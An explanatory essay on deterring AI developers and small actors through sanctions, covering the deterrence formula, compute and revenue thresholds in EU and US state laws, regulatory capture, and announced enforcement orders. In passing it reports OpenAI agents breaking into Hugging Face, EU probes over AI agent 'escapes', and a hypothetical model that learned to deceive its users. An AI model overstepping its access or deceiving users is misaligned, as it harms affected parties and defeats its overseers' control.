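# Deterring large AI developers and small actors: when regulators can credibly threaten sanctions

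## What does it take for a regulator's threat to deter?

Deterrence means preventing an act by making people expect to lose more than they gain from it. A regulator that relies on deterrence publishes a rule and a penalty, looks for violations, and punishes some of those it finds to discourage others. Tax authorities, police forces and environmental agencies have long worked this way, and in 2026 California and the European Union began applying the method to companies that build advanced AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI companies to publish plans for preventing catastrophic harm from their models and to follow those plans. The European Commission's AI Office began enforcing the AI Act against providers of general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026, as reported in Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*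 (2026).

Those a government might want to deter fall roughly into two groups. Major developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that spend enough on training AI to fall under laws aimed at the most capable models. Minor actors are small companies, hobbyists, anonymous groups or individuals who build, modify or run AI models below the legal thresholds.

The main worry with a major developer is that it will skip precautions, because safety tests and safeguards cost money and delay a release while competitors move ahead. In an early dispute of this kind, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own safety framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI replied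 that the safeguards applied only to models that could also operate independently for long periods, and that this model could not. A second worry is that a developer will test or release a dangerous system carelessly. A coalition of state attorneys general made that accusation after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 (Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

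The worry about small actors is usually misuse. Someone might download an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can copy and run), remove its safeguards and offer a tool that makes sexual images of real people without their consent. From 2 December 2026, the EU bans AI systems that generate such images. Large companies can raise the same concern, and the European Commission had already opened an investigation into X over similar images made with its Grok tool.

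### The basic condition

The modern theory of deterrence starts with a 1968 article by the economist Gary Becker, reprinted as Becker (1974), *Crime and Punishment*. Becker assumed that a person commits an offence when the expected benefit exceeds what the person could get by spending the same time and resources on something else. Offenders, on this view, need no special psychology; their benefits and costs differ from other people's. If Y is the income from the offence, f the punishment expressed in money, p the probability of conviction and U the value the person puts on money, the offence is worth

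p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y).

For an actor who cares only about the average outcome in money, and is therefore "risk-neutral", this reduces to something much simpler. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, a survey of the economics that followed Becker, give the rule that an individual commits a harmful act only if the gain exceeds the expected fine. Writing g for the gain and s for the sanction, a threat deters when

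p × s > g.

The left-hand side is the expected sanction, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the probability p that the regulator will impose it. That probability is the chance that the regulator detects the violation multiplied by the chance that it imposes a sanction after detection. Polinsky and Shavell count the money a violator saves by skipping a precaution as a gain, and this is the usual kind of gain for an AI developer.

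Suppose a developer gains €200 million by skipping a safeguard, because it saves the cost and reaches the market earlier. The regulator has a 0.5 chance of detecting this and, if it does, a 0.4 chance of successfully imposing a €600 million fine. The overall chance of a fine is 0.2 and the expected fine is €120 million, so the developer can expect to profit from skipping the safeguard even though the fine is three times the gain.

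| Case | Detection | Sanction once detected | Amount lost | Expected sanction | Gain | Deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, first case | 0.5 | 0.4 | €600m | €120m | €200m | No |
| Developer, firmer follow-through | 0.5 | 0.8 | €600m | €240m | €200m | Yes |
| Developer, doubled fine | 0.5 | 0.4 | €1.2bn | €240m | €200m | Yes |
| Hobbyist, fine on paper | 0.02 | 0.25 | €1m | €5,000 | €2,000 | Yes |
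| Hobbyist, fine as collected | 0.02 | 0.25 | €20,000 | €100 | €2,000 | No |

Raising the second probability to 0.8 would deter the developer without a larger fine or better detection. Doubling the fine would also deter it, but the law may not allow a fine that large. The Commission can fine AI developers up to 3% of yearly sales, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, so it could impose even the €600 million fine only on a company with yearly sales of at least €20 billion. The example also assumes that the developer keeps its €200 million after paying the fine. If the regulator could take that away too, the loss would rise to €800 million and the expected sanction to €160 million, which is still too little to deter the developer.

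The hobbyist's figures are equally invented, but the low probability is not outlandish. Polinsky and Shavell cite an estimate that a drunk driver in the United States faced about a 0.3% chance of arrest, lower than the 0.5% assumed here. A fine of €1 million looks sufficient until the regulator tries to collect it from someone who owns €20,000. The real expected sanction is then €100, and making punishment ten times as likely would bring it only to €1,000. (A later section takes up inability to pay.)

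For the developer, the break-even probability is one in three, so a regulator can deter while missing most violations. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) reaches a similar figure by modeling agreements between states to hold back AI development. In its starting case, a 32% chance of detecting a secret advance in time makes cheating no better than cooperating, but a state that cheats anyway still succeeds about 68% of the time. Meeting the break-even condition therefore removes the incentive to cheat but does not protect against an actor who miscalculates or does not care, which matters more when the harm cannot be undone.

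### Why certainty usually counts for more than severity

In the formula, p and s are interchangeable. Raising p requires paying inspectors and lawyers, while raising s in a statute costs almost nothing. Polinsky and Shavell show that if violators are risk-neutral, the cheapest policy is the largest possible fine combined with a low probability of detection. An understaffed AI regulator might find this policy attractive.

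Evidence from criminal justice gives little support to the idea that harsher penalties are an effective deterrent. *Deterrence* (Nagin, 2013), a criminologist's review written for economists, found that changes in police presence had consistent deterrent effects, while lengthening already long prison sentences had at most a modest effect. A later chapter by Nagin, also titled *Deterrence*, reviewed individual studies. One found no significant drop in offending in Florida at age 18, when young people become subject to much harsher adult courts. Another found that California's "three strikes" law, which threatened people with two serious convictions with 25 years or more for a third, lowered their arrest rates by about 20%, but probably at a cost well above the value of the crimes avoided. By contrast, doubling police patrols at crime hot spots in a randomised experiment cut total crime calls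 by 6% to 13%.

Nagin offers two explanations for why the probability of being caught deters more than the severity of the punishment. First, much of what offenders suffer when caught is informal, such as the disapproval of family and friends and the loss of standing or work, and it begins with the arrest, regardless of the sentence. Second, severity has diminishing returns, since the first months of a prison term add more to the threat than the twentieth year does. Becker instead showed that, within his model, offenders who respond more to the probability of punishment than to its size must have a taste for risk.

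The sanction still matters. In another experiment that Nagin describes, people paid overdue court fines when they faced a short but nearly certain spell in jail, and the certainty worked because jail is unpleasant.

It is less clear how far these findings apply to AI companies, because they come mostly from street crime. When German soldiers arrested the whole Danish police force in 1944, robberies rose sharply but fraud was less affected, and a breach of an AI safety law has more in common with fraud. A company with a legal department may also weigh a large, unlikely fine more coolly than a car thief weighs a long sentence. Nagin adds that the evidence is almost entirely about the chance of apprehension, with little about the chance of punishment afterwards. In the worked example, raising the chance of punishment after detection from 0.4 to 0.8 satisfies the formula, but the research on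 policing does not show that it would change behaviour as much as better detection would.

Regulators still have a practical reason to concentrate on probability. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same condition to firms under India's data-protection law. It assumes a compliance cost of 100 million rupees, a maximum penalty of 2.5 billion and a reputational loss of 1 billion. A firm then complies if the joint chance of a breach and a sanction exceeds about 3%, and the paper concludes that the regulator's capacity to detect violations matters more than the size of the fine. The conclusion holds because the penalties are far larger than the cost of complying. In the AI developer example, where the gain is a third of the fine, the probability needed is 33%.

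### Perceived risk

Nobody deciding whether to break a rule knows the true value of p. Polinsky and Shavell point out that behaviour depends on the probability and sanction that the violator perceives, and that violators may take a year or more to notice a change in enforcement. If the developer in the example still believes that 0.4 of detected violations end in a sanction when the real figure has risen to 0.8, it will skip the safeguard and may well pay the €600 million for a violation that the regulator could have prevented.

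Research broadly supports the emphasis on perception. Tyler's paper on perceptual deterrence for the research firm NSI (2024) reports that studies of perceived certainty typically find a significant influence on behaviour. It ranks the likelihood of punishment as most important, followed by its speed and then its size. But a change in perceived risk does not always change behaviour. One study in Nagin's chapter found that young men raised their estimate of the risk of jail for car theft by about 5 percentage points when they reached adulthood, but it found no convincing change in the offences they reported committing.

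Developers have difficulty estimating p for AI law because there is hardly any record of enforcement. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, less than a month after its powers began, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. This quick start plausibly raises the perceived chance of detection, but developers can infer much less from it about the chance of a fine.

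### What a regulator can threaten

A fine is the simplest sanction, and Becker noted that it costs society little because the money merely changes hands. A corrective order makes the violator fix the problem, such as by carrying out a test it skipped. The AI Office can both impose fines and demand corrective steps. Suspension stops an activity, such as offering a model to customers, until the company complies. Loss of market access shuts a company or product out of a jurisdiction. This could cost a developer with large sales there far more than a fine, but a hobbyist who sells nothing would lose little.

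Damages go to the victims, who usually have to bring the case themselves. Polinsky and Shavell observe that private suits work well only when victims know who hurt them. Damages also come only after the harm, whereas a regulator can punish the dangerous act itself, with a smaller penalty. In their example, a substandard chemical tank has a 10% chance of causing a $10 million spill, so a $1 million penalty that is sure to be imposed for using the tank deters as well as a $10 million penalty after a spill.

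Prison is expensive for the state, so economists generally recommend it only where fines fall short, as they do for people with few assets. Fines can also fall short for employees of a rich company, because the most an employer can do is cut their pay or dismiss them. Becker converted all these punishments into money, so any of them can stand in for s. The cost of a prison term is the offender's lost earnings plus whatever the offender would pay to avoid confinement.

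### Five requirements

Five things have to be in place for any of these sanctions to deter. The expected sanction is the product of detection, attribution, the sanction itself and the will to impose it, so it is close to zero if any one of them is.

1. A known rule. The actor must be able to tell what the law forbids. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI called the wording of its own framework "ambiguous", and the Hugging Face break-in fell outside California's disclosure and enforcement rules altogether, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

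2. Detection. Someone has to notice the violation. For large developers the AI Office can demand documents and, if those are insufficient, evaluate a model itself. It can also help to reward confession. Polinsky and Shavell give the case of a $1,000 fine with a 10% chance of detection: charging $99 to violators who report themselves makes reporting worthwhile and barely weakens deterrence. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident itself.

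3. Attribution. The regulator must connect the act to a person or company and prove the connection. A company that sells a model under its own name has largely settled the matter. An anonymous account that uploads a modified one has not.

4. A sanction that hurts. The loss has to exceed g divided by p, and the regulator has to be able to collect it. With the 0.2 probability of the first example, that means more than €1 billion.

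5. The will to impose it. A regulator with limited enforcement capacity has to choose its cases, and punishing a powerful company can be costly for the regulator too. Bloomberg reported in December 2026 that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, and that these could escalate tensions with the United States. A developer that expects such pressure to make the Commission back down will put a low value on p, however good the evidence against it.

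## Why do proposals put the rules on a few large developers?

Most laws aimed at advanced AI apply only to companies above a certain size or models above a certain scale. One reason is that a regulator can find a large developer, prove what it did and collect a fine from it. Supporters of these laws also argue that the most serious new risks appear first inside the companies that build the most capable models.

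The first reason is cost. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) wrote that frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce, and that five to ten US firms produce them. They cited no source for that count, which dates from July 2025. The argument would still hold if the true number were 15.

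Spending on this scale is hard to hide. A developer has to buy or rent very large numbers of specialised chips and run them in data centres that use a lot of power, so chip makers, cloud companies, electricity suppliers and investors all know something about the project. A hobbyist who modifies a downloaded model leaves far fewer traces. But outsiders may know that a company is training a large model without knowing whether it has skipped a safety test. State laws therefore also require developers to report to the authorities, and some add independent audits or protection for whistleblowers.

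Large developers also have assets, staff, customers and a fixed address. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer may not build, offer or run a frontier model in the state until it files a statement listing its business names, office addresses, main owners and three contact people. Large developers also risk losing customers. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the laws in California, New York and Illinois apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users there, wherever the developer is based.

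Regulators have few people who understand frontier AI, and Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that this would remain true even with unlimited money. They want the available attention to go where the need is greatest. With a short list of regulated companies, staff can get to know each one, and the state can send those companies the bill. New York's law divides the cost of running its scheme among the large developers. (A later section works through the arithmetic of limited enforcement.)

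The main alternative is to regulate how people use AI, which covers many more actors. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that materially affect access to jobs, loans or other services. They read its definitions as broad enough to cover a company that merely advertises a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. They add that users can do little about some risks. If a model has learned during training to deceive people, a bank or hospital that buys access to it will probably not be able to tell.

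### From regulating models to regulating companies

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, an early version of the idea, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) proposed special rules for general-purpose models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert design a biological weapon. They gave three reasons for singling these models out: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and the capabilities can spread quickly to others. They wanted safety standards, registration and reporting requirements that would let governments see what developers were doing, and some means of enforcement, possibly including licences.

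To find the models in question, Anderljung and colleagues suggested starting with those that had used a very large amount of training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). They warned that better data and algorithms could also produce a leading model, and conceded that their definition was too imprecise for a statute.

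SB 1047, a 2024 bill in California's legislature, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations (a hundred trillion trillion), and a later amendment added a minimum of $100 million in computing costs. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the bill placed duties on computing providers and auditors as well as developers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Critics had objected to new liability for harms, mandatory "shutdown" capabilities and identity checks on cloud customers, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The state then commissioned advice on a lighter approach, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach, which became the basis of SB 53.

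Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed a different change, entity-based regulation, which regulates companies based on what they are and do as organisations. In their sample wording, the rules apply to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The figure is illustrative, and they say lawmakers could choose another amount or count only spending on compute.

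Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers resemble banks in that their products can turn risky overnight if the company is badly run. Regulators supervise banks themselves for this reason, whereas they can approve drugs one by one because a drug does not normally become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. An AI developer could let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, fail to vet an employee who sabotages its safety systems, or use a model internally to trade on financial markets. Rules about the properties of individual models would not address much of this.

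### Where the lines are now

The EU and the three US states with frontier AI laws all set training-compute thresholds, but only the states add a test of company size. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", which brings extra duties for its provider. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent.

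*California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) sets two tiers of developers. A "frontier developer" has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. Only large frontier developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Other frontier developers have lighter duties, such as publishing basic facts about each new model and reporting serious safety incidents.

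The first version of New York's RAISE Act defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million on compute to train frontier models (JD Supra). On 27 March 2026 (BillSponsor, *New York Senate Bill 8828*, 2026), the governor signed an amendment that replaced this spending test with California's revenue test (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with the same thresholds and a new duty to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

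Anthropic has proposed a federal law that mixes these tests. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay by its chief executive Dario Amodei, would apply the rules to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, but only if the developer earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

| Law or proposal | Status | Training compute | Company size | Other features |
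|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | In force | More than 10^25 FLOP | No test | Commission can designate models below the line |
| California SB 53 | In force | More than 10^26 FLOP | Revenue above $500m, with affiliates | Lighter duties if only the compute test is met |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Signed March 2026 | More than 10^26 FLOP | Revenue above $500m, with affiliates | Exempts academic research at accredited colleges in the state |
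| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026 | More than 10^26 FLOP | Revenue above $500m, with affiliates | Yearly independent audit |
| Anthropic's federal proposal | Published June 2026 | More than 10^25 FLOP | AI revenue above $500m or AI R&D above $1bn | Either size test is enough |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording | Illustration, 2025 | No test | AI R&D above $1bn a year | Counts planned spending |

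The size tests can give different results for the same company. A start-up that has raised $3 billion, spends $2 billion a year on research and has nothing to sell yet would meet both Anthropic's test and Ball and Ramakrishnan's if it trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. In the three states it would be a frontier developer but not a large one, so it would owe no plan for managing catastrophic risks. In New York, the RAISE Act clause that lets the attorney general seek civil penalties for failing to report an incident, or for misleading the public about risk, applies only to large frontier developers. The start-up would have duties on both matters, but that clause would not penalize it for breaching them.

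A bank with $50 billion in revenue that trained a model of the same size would count as large in all three states. Under Anthropic's wording, it would count only if it earned enough from AI or spent enough on developing it. This may be the better result if the aim is to reach companies whose main business is frontier AI, but someone would have to decide which of the bank's revenue is "AI-related".

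### Why training compute is a weakening proxy

Nobody has shown that models become dangerous at 10^25 or 10^26 operations. Supporters of SB 1047 mostly defended its threshold as a rough way to catch the generation of models after GPT-4. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that this proxy is getting worse, though they don't object to rough proxies in general.

In September 2024, the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1, a "reasoning model" that works through a problem in intermediate steps before it answers. Such a model does better on many tasks when it can use more computing power on each question. A training threshold does not count this "inference compute" because the model uses it after training. Two models with the same training compute can therefore differ considerably in what they can do.

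OpenAI also released a much smaller version, o1-mini, that could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought SB 1047 almost certainly did not cover it. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in those subjects. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubted that either small model had crossed the 10^26 threshold, although OpenAI had not disclosed the figures. A company can also run dozens or hundreds of small models together on one task, and this is not obviously safer than running one large model.

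New York's original law covered some small models. It applied to those made by distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, if the compute cost more than $5 million. The amended definition drops this provision. California's law has the same gap, even for large developers. Its required safety plan covers only their frontier models, and a small, separately trained model does not count as one, however capable it is.

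Measuring the compute is another problem. Developers once used about 99% of it for pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and the rest for later refinement. By 2025, industry observers estimated that refinement took 10% to 20%. If a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and refinement makes up 20% of the total, the total is 1.125 × 10^26. That is over the American threshold, while pretraining alone is under it. California, New York and Illinois all count refinement, but their definitions do not mention the compute used to generate artificial training data, or a failed run that the developer restarts from an earlier point. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise both issues and also ask what should happen if a model keeps learning after release.

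A developer near the threshold has an incentive to choose the answers that keep it below, or to stop training slightly early. Regulators would then need to audit training records, and both sides would spend effort on a question that has little to do with safety. Ball and Ramakrishnan present this as a prediction and give no example of a developer doing it. It also seems less likely among the leading companies, which would have to give up performance to keep their best models under 10^26, and would avoid what are so far mostly duties to publish and report. A company further behind, whose model would only just cross the threshold, has more to gain from staying under it.

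Fixed thresholds also catch more models each year as computing gets cheaper. Crowell & Moring report that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 today, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Several of these will belong to the same company, so the number of regulated developers should grow more slowly. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, and the problem has arrived sooner there. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models were expected to cross it within months. He also reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so.

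So compute thresholds can miss small models that are dangerous and cover large ones that no longer stand out. Raising the threshold helps only with the second problem. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the state's definitions, considering whether developers can tell in advance if they are covered and whether outsiders can verify it. The legislature would still have to act on the advice. The European Commission can change the EU threshold without new legislation but has not yet done so.

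Mark Warner's Secure AI Act, a US Senate bill, defines frontier models by capability and not by a fixed amount of compute, according to King & Spalding. This approach is difficult because a developer often cannot know what a model will be able to do before training it, and researchers disagree about how to measure the most worrying properties. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if discovering a dangerous capability brings a company under the law, the company has a reason not to look. Such a rule would make the job harder for a regulator that depends on companies to find and report problems. The incentive objection has less force against the EU's arrangement, because the Commission can designate a model itself and most of the largest models are already covered by their compute.

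### What a spending test fixes and what it misses

Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion test avoids most of these measurement problems. It counts spending on pretraining, reasoning and artificial data alike, because all of it is research and development. A company cannot escape the test by making its models smaller. Regulators can require the company to report at regular intervals on everything it is training or running, so they do not have to decide when an updated model counts as a new one. Budgets also change more slowly than technical methods and are easier for legislators without technical training to follow.

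A developer could avoid the test by splitting its spending among several companies. Three subsidiaries that each spend $400 million would all fall below the threshold, though together they spend $1.2 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, for example by asking whether the same people control them, and that such splitting would be easy to notice in so small an industry. Their sample wording does not combine affiliates' spending, but the state laws do this for revenue, and a spending law could copy that clause.

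Other weaknesses are harder to repair. The phrase "plans to spend" covers a new company before its first large training run, but a regulator would have to prove what the company planned. The sample definition of covered research turns on whether the developer's "express or foreseeable aim" is a model with broad, roughly human abilities, so lawyers would argue about aims instead of FLOP. Spending is also still a proxy, so a company that found a much cheaper way to build a leading model would stay under $1 billion and outside the law when a regulator would most want to know about it.

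The authors worry most about dangerous capabilities spreading to many actors behind the frontier. If that happens, they think entity-based rules would still be necessary but might not be enough, and they admit they do not have "any very good answer" for the rest, which a later section discusses. California's legislature similarly acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

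A combination of tests looks better than any one alone. A compute test can identify companies that train very large models, including those with no revenue yet, while a spending test can identify companies that are strong in other ways. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a compute trigger attached to company-wide duties could be a sensible intermediate step. The states require a company to pass both tests before its full duties apply, which keeps the list short but leaves out the well-funded start-up in the example above. A law that applied when a company passed either test would include that start-up but make the list longer. The question is still open in California. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a guide to putting the state's SB 53 into practice, treat the choice of which companies to cover as one of the decisions that will shape the law.

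### Do these rules protect the companies they regulate?

Critics of frontier regulation argue that it entrenches incumbents, because many compliance costs do not grow with the size of the company. Suppose an audit and the staff to support it cost $5 million a year. A developer with $600 million in annual revenue would spend about 0.8% of its revenue on them, and one with $60 billion would spend less than 0.01%. Licences could harm competition more, since a new developer might have to wait for permission that established companies already hold.

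The usual reply is that high thresholds spare start-ups altogether. California's SB 53 lists "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" among its aims. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers under the New York law. Most AI start-ups fall into this group. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a high enough spending test to reduce the pressure towards market concentration, since the largest companies would bear costs that their smaller rivals would not. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank usually sceptical of regulation, praised the Californian law's limited reach in *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, but had doubts about the definition of a frontier model.

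This reply is convincing for a start-up with 20 employees. It is weaker for a company that has nearly caught up with the leaders, because that company takes on the full set of duties just as it becomes a serious competitor. A lower threshold puts more companies in this position. France and Germany pushed to raise the EU's threshold to ease the burden on local firms, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). Their lobbying is some evidence that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, with no revenue test, reaches companies that their governments regard as challengers. US lawmakers have moved towards sparing such companies. The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft, would add a revenue test even to the basic category of frontier developer, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

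Large developers have a mixed record on these laws, though they should have welcomed them if they expected to be shielded from competition. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, sent New York's governor a letter urging a veto of the RAISE Act (Kiowa County Press). OpenAI opposed California's law before asking the state to toughen it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal legislation, according to the advocacy group ARI (2026). A company's public position does not show whether it supports federal legislation because it wants to limit competition, because it expects regulation anyway and prefers one national law to several state laws, or because it is worried about the risks.

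There is also no direct evidence yet on whether such laws affect competition by changing who enters the market or survives in it. SB 53 has been in force only since January 2026, and the Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, postpones its main duties until 2028.

Exempting start-ups does nothing to reduce the separate problem of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. It may even make capture worse, because the regulator deals constantly with the same few companies, with no smaller ones present to disagree with them. The large companies also know far more about frontier models than any government does. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that the public currently relies on large developers for knowledge of the risks, and expect this to continue even under strong regulation.

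Developers have helped to shape the rules. Staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft contributed to Anderljung and colleagues' 2023 paper. Illinois legislators amended SB 315 to address concerns from Anthropic and others about auditors' qualifications, the content of audits and the protection of confidential information (Rewind 93.5). Those amendments may have made the audits more workable, more comfortable for the companies, or both. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found a clearer sign of self-interest in OpenAI's federal proposal, which gave much more detail on how federal law would override state laws than on how to define the thresholds or measure the models.

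The same small group of experts also moves between government, research and the companies. Ball joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy after writing the entity-based proposal and now works at OpenAI. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, has since joined Anthropic. Michael Chen, who also co-wrote it, has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' incident reports. California is therefore recruiting from the same few people as the companies it has to supervise, and the companies can usually pay more, though none of this proves that anyone has bent a rule.

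## Why can limited enforcement restrain a few actors but not many?

A regulator with a small staff can bring only a few cases a year, so its threat of sanctions weakens as more actors break the rule at once. If one developer out of ten skips a safety test, the regulator can give that company its full attention. If all ten skip it, each can reasonably hope that the regulator will go after another company.

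In *When Brute Force Fails*, a report on crime control for the US Justice Department, Kleiman (2005) compared offenders to prey animals, which find safety in numbers. He argued that when offences are common, they "swamp" the enforcement system. The risk to each offender falls, so more people offend, and the risk falls again. The same police force can therefore face either a high or a low crime rate among the same people. Either rate can last because each is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour.

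Kleiman and the economists who studied this problem wrote about crime, taxes and pollution. Applying their results to AI developers and hobbyists is an inference, and the figures in the AI examples are invented.

### One capacity, two outcomes

The developer in the earlier example gains €200 million by skipping a safeguard and risks a €600 million fine. Suppose there are ten such companies, and the regulator notices every violation but can bring only one case a year, against a violator it picks at random.

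| Developers violating | Chance of a fine for each | Expected fine | Does violating pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | €600m | No |
| 2 | 50% | €300m | No |
| 3 | 33% | €200m | Break-even |
| 4 | 25% | €150m | Yes |
| 10 | 10% | €60m | Yes |

If all ten companies comply, none wants to be the first to violate, and the regulator never has to bring its one case. If all ten violate, a company that stopped alone would give up €200 million to avoid an expected fine of €60 million, so none wants to stop. The same law, budget and fine can therefore produce either outcome. With C cases a year, a fine s and a gain g, violating becomes profitable once the number of violators exceeds C × s / g, which is three in this example.

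*The dynamics of deterrence* (Kleiman and Kilmer, 2009) concludes from this kind of tipping that raising the chance of punishment for each violation can reduce the total amount of punishment, if potential offenders respond strongly enough to threats. With one case a year and ten violators, the regulator in the example imposes a fine every year without deterring anyone. With four cases, a developer that violates the rules faces at least a 40% chance of a fine, or an expected fine of at least €240 million, so every developer complies whatever it expects the others to do. The regulator then has nobody to fine, and it could go back to one case a year as long as the developers expected one another to keep complying.

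### Announcing who comes first

Extra capacity costs money, and a regulator may not get it. A blog post about the paper, Kleiman's *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement*, uses a two-person example to show that setting the order of punishment can deter violations without extra capacity. Al and Bob can each obey a rule at a cost of $10 or break it and risk a $15 penalty, and the enforcer can punish only one of them per round. If both break the rule, each faces a 50% chance of the penalty, which costs $7.50 on average. That is less than the cost of obeying, so both break it. But if the enforcer announces that it will punish Al if both violate, Al obeys. Bob would then be the only violator and certain to be punished, so he obeys too.

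*Making the Most of Limited Government Capacity* (Chassang, Del Carpio and Kapon, 2020) analyses this for any number of people, using tax collection as an example. Each of N taxpayers owes the same amount, D. The government can audit only a share α of them, and an audit recovers only D. Before auditing, the government lets everyone settle for a price P, and it then audits only those who refuse. Settling corresponds to obeying a rule, P to what an actor loses by obeying, and D to what it loses if punished.

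If the government chooses at random which refusers to audit, any price from αD to D can be an equilibrium, and the rules don't determine which one occurs. Suppose an audit would cost a taxpayer €100 (D) and the government can audit 10% of taxpayers (α). Everyone might accept a price just under €100, since anyone who refused alone would certainly be audited. Or everyone might refuse to pay more than €10, since each person has only a 10% chance of an audit when everyone refuses.

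Now suppose the government numbers the taxpayers, tells them their numbers, and commits to auditing refusers in that order. A single audit is then enough to make any number of taxpayers settle at any price below D. Chassang and colleagues prove this by induction. Taxpayer 1 would certainly be audited for refusing, so taxpayer 1 settles whatever the others do. Taxpayer 2 can work this out and knows the audit is still available, so taxpayer 2 settles too. In general, if the first k taxpayers settle, taxpayer k + 1 would certainly be audited for refusing and also settles. Every taxpayer therefore settles, and the government never has to carry out its audit.

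The order can be arbitrary, as long as people know their place in it and believe the government will follow it. (A later section discusses why a regulator might not dare to start with the company at the top.) The order can also depend on events. In Boston's Operation Ceasefire, which Chassang and colleagues cite, police promised to concentrate on the first gang to commit a murder after a certain date. An AI regulator could similarly commit its whole enforcement budget to the first developer that breaks a new rule.

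Such an order treats two equally guilty companies differently. Chassang and colleagues think people would accept this, because everyone who complies gets the same terms and the difference affects only those who refuse. A company that is fined while its rivals escape a fine for the same violation may be less willing to accept it.

### When some actors will violate anyway

The induction proof fails if someone near the top of the list breaks the rule regardless of the threat and uses up the audit. Chassang and colleagues allow for this by assuming that each person has a probability q of being unable to comply. In tax collection, such a person might have no cash or never have learned of the debt. Among developers, it could be a company that misreads the rule or makes a mistake, and among hobbyists, someone who has never heard of the law or doesn't care about it.

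Suppose the regulator of ten developers can bring only one case, and q is 5%. The first developer in line still faces certain punishment if it breaks the rules. The second faces a 95% chance, because there is a 5% chance that the first has used up the case. The tenth faces a chance of about 63% (0.95^9), because the case is still available only if all nine developers ahead of it comply. A fine of about 1.6 times the gain is therefore enough to deter the tenth developer. The €600 million fine in the example is three times the gain, so every developer that can comply does.

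If the regulator instead picked violators at random, and every developer that could comply did so, each developer would face about an 80% chance of punishment, the same as the average across the ten places in line. Announcing an order therefore does not make punishment more likely on average when most developers comply. It helps by ruling out the bad outcome, in which all ten violate and each faces a 10% chance.

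These results are sensitive to q and to the number of cases the regulator can bring. At a q of 20%, the tenth developer's chance falls to 13%, so deterring it would take a fine of about 7.5 times the gain. At a q of 5%, being able to bring two cases instead of one would raise the chance from 63% to 93%.

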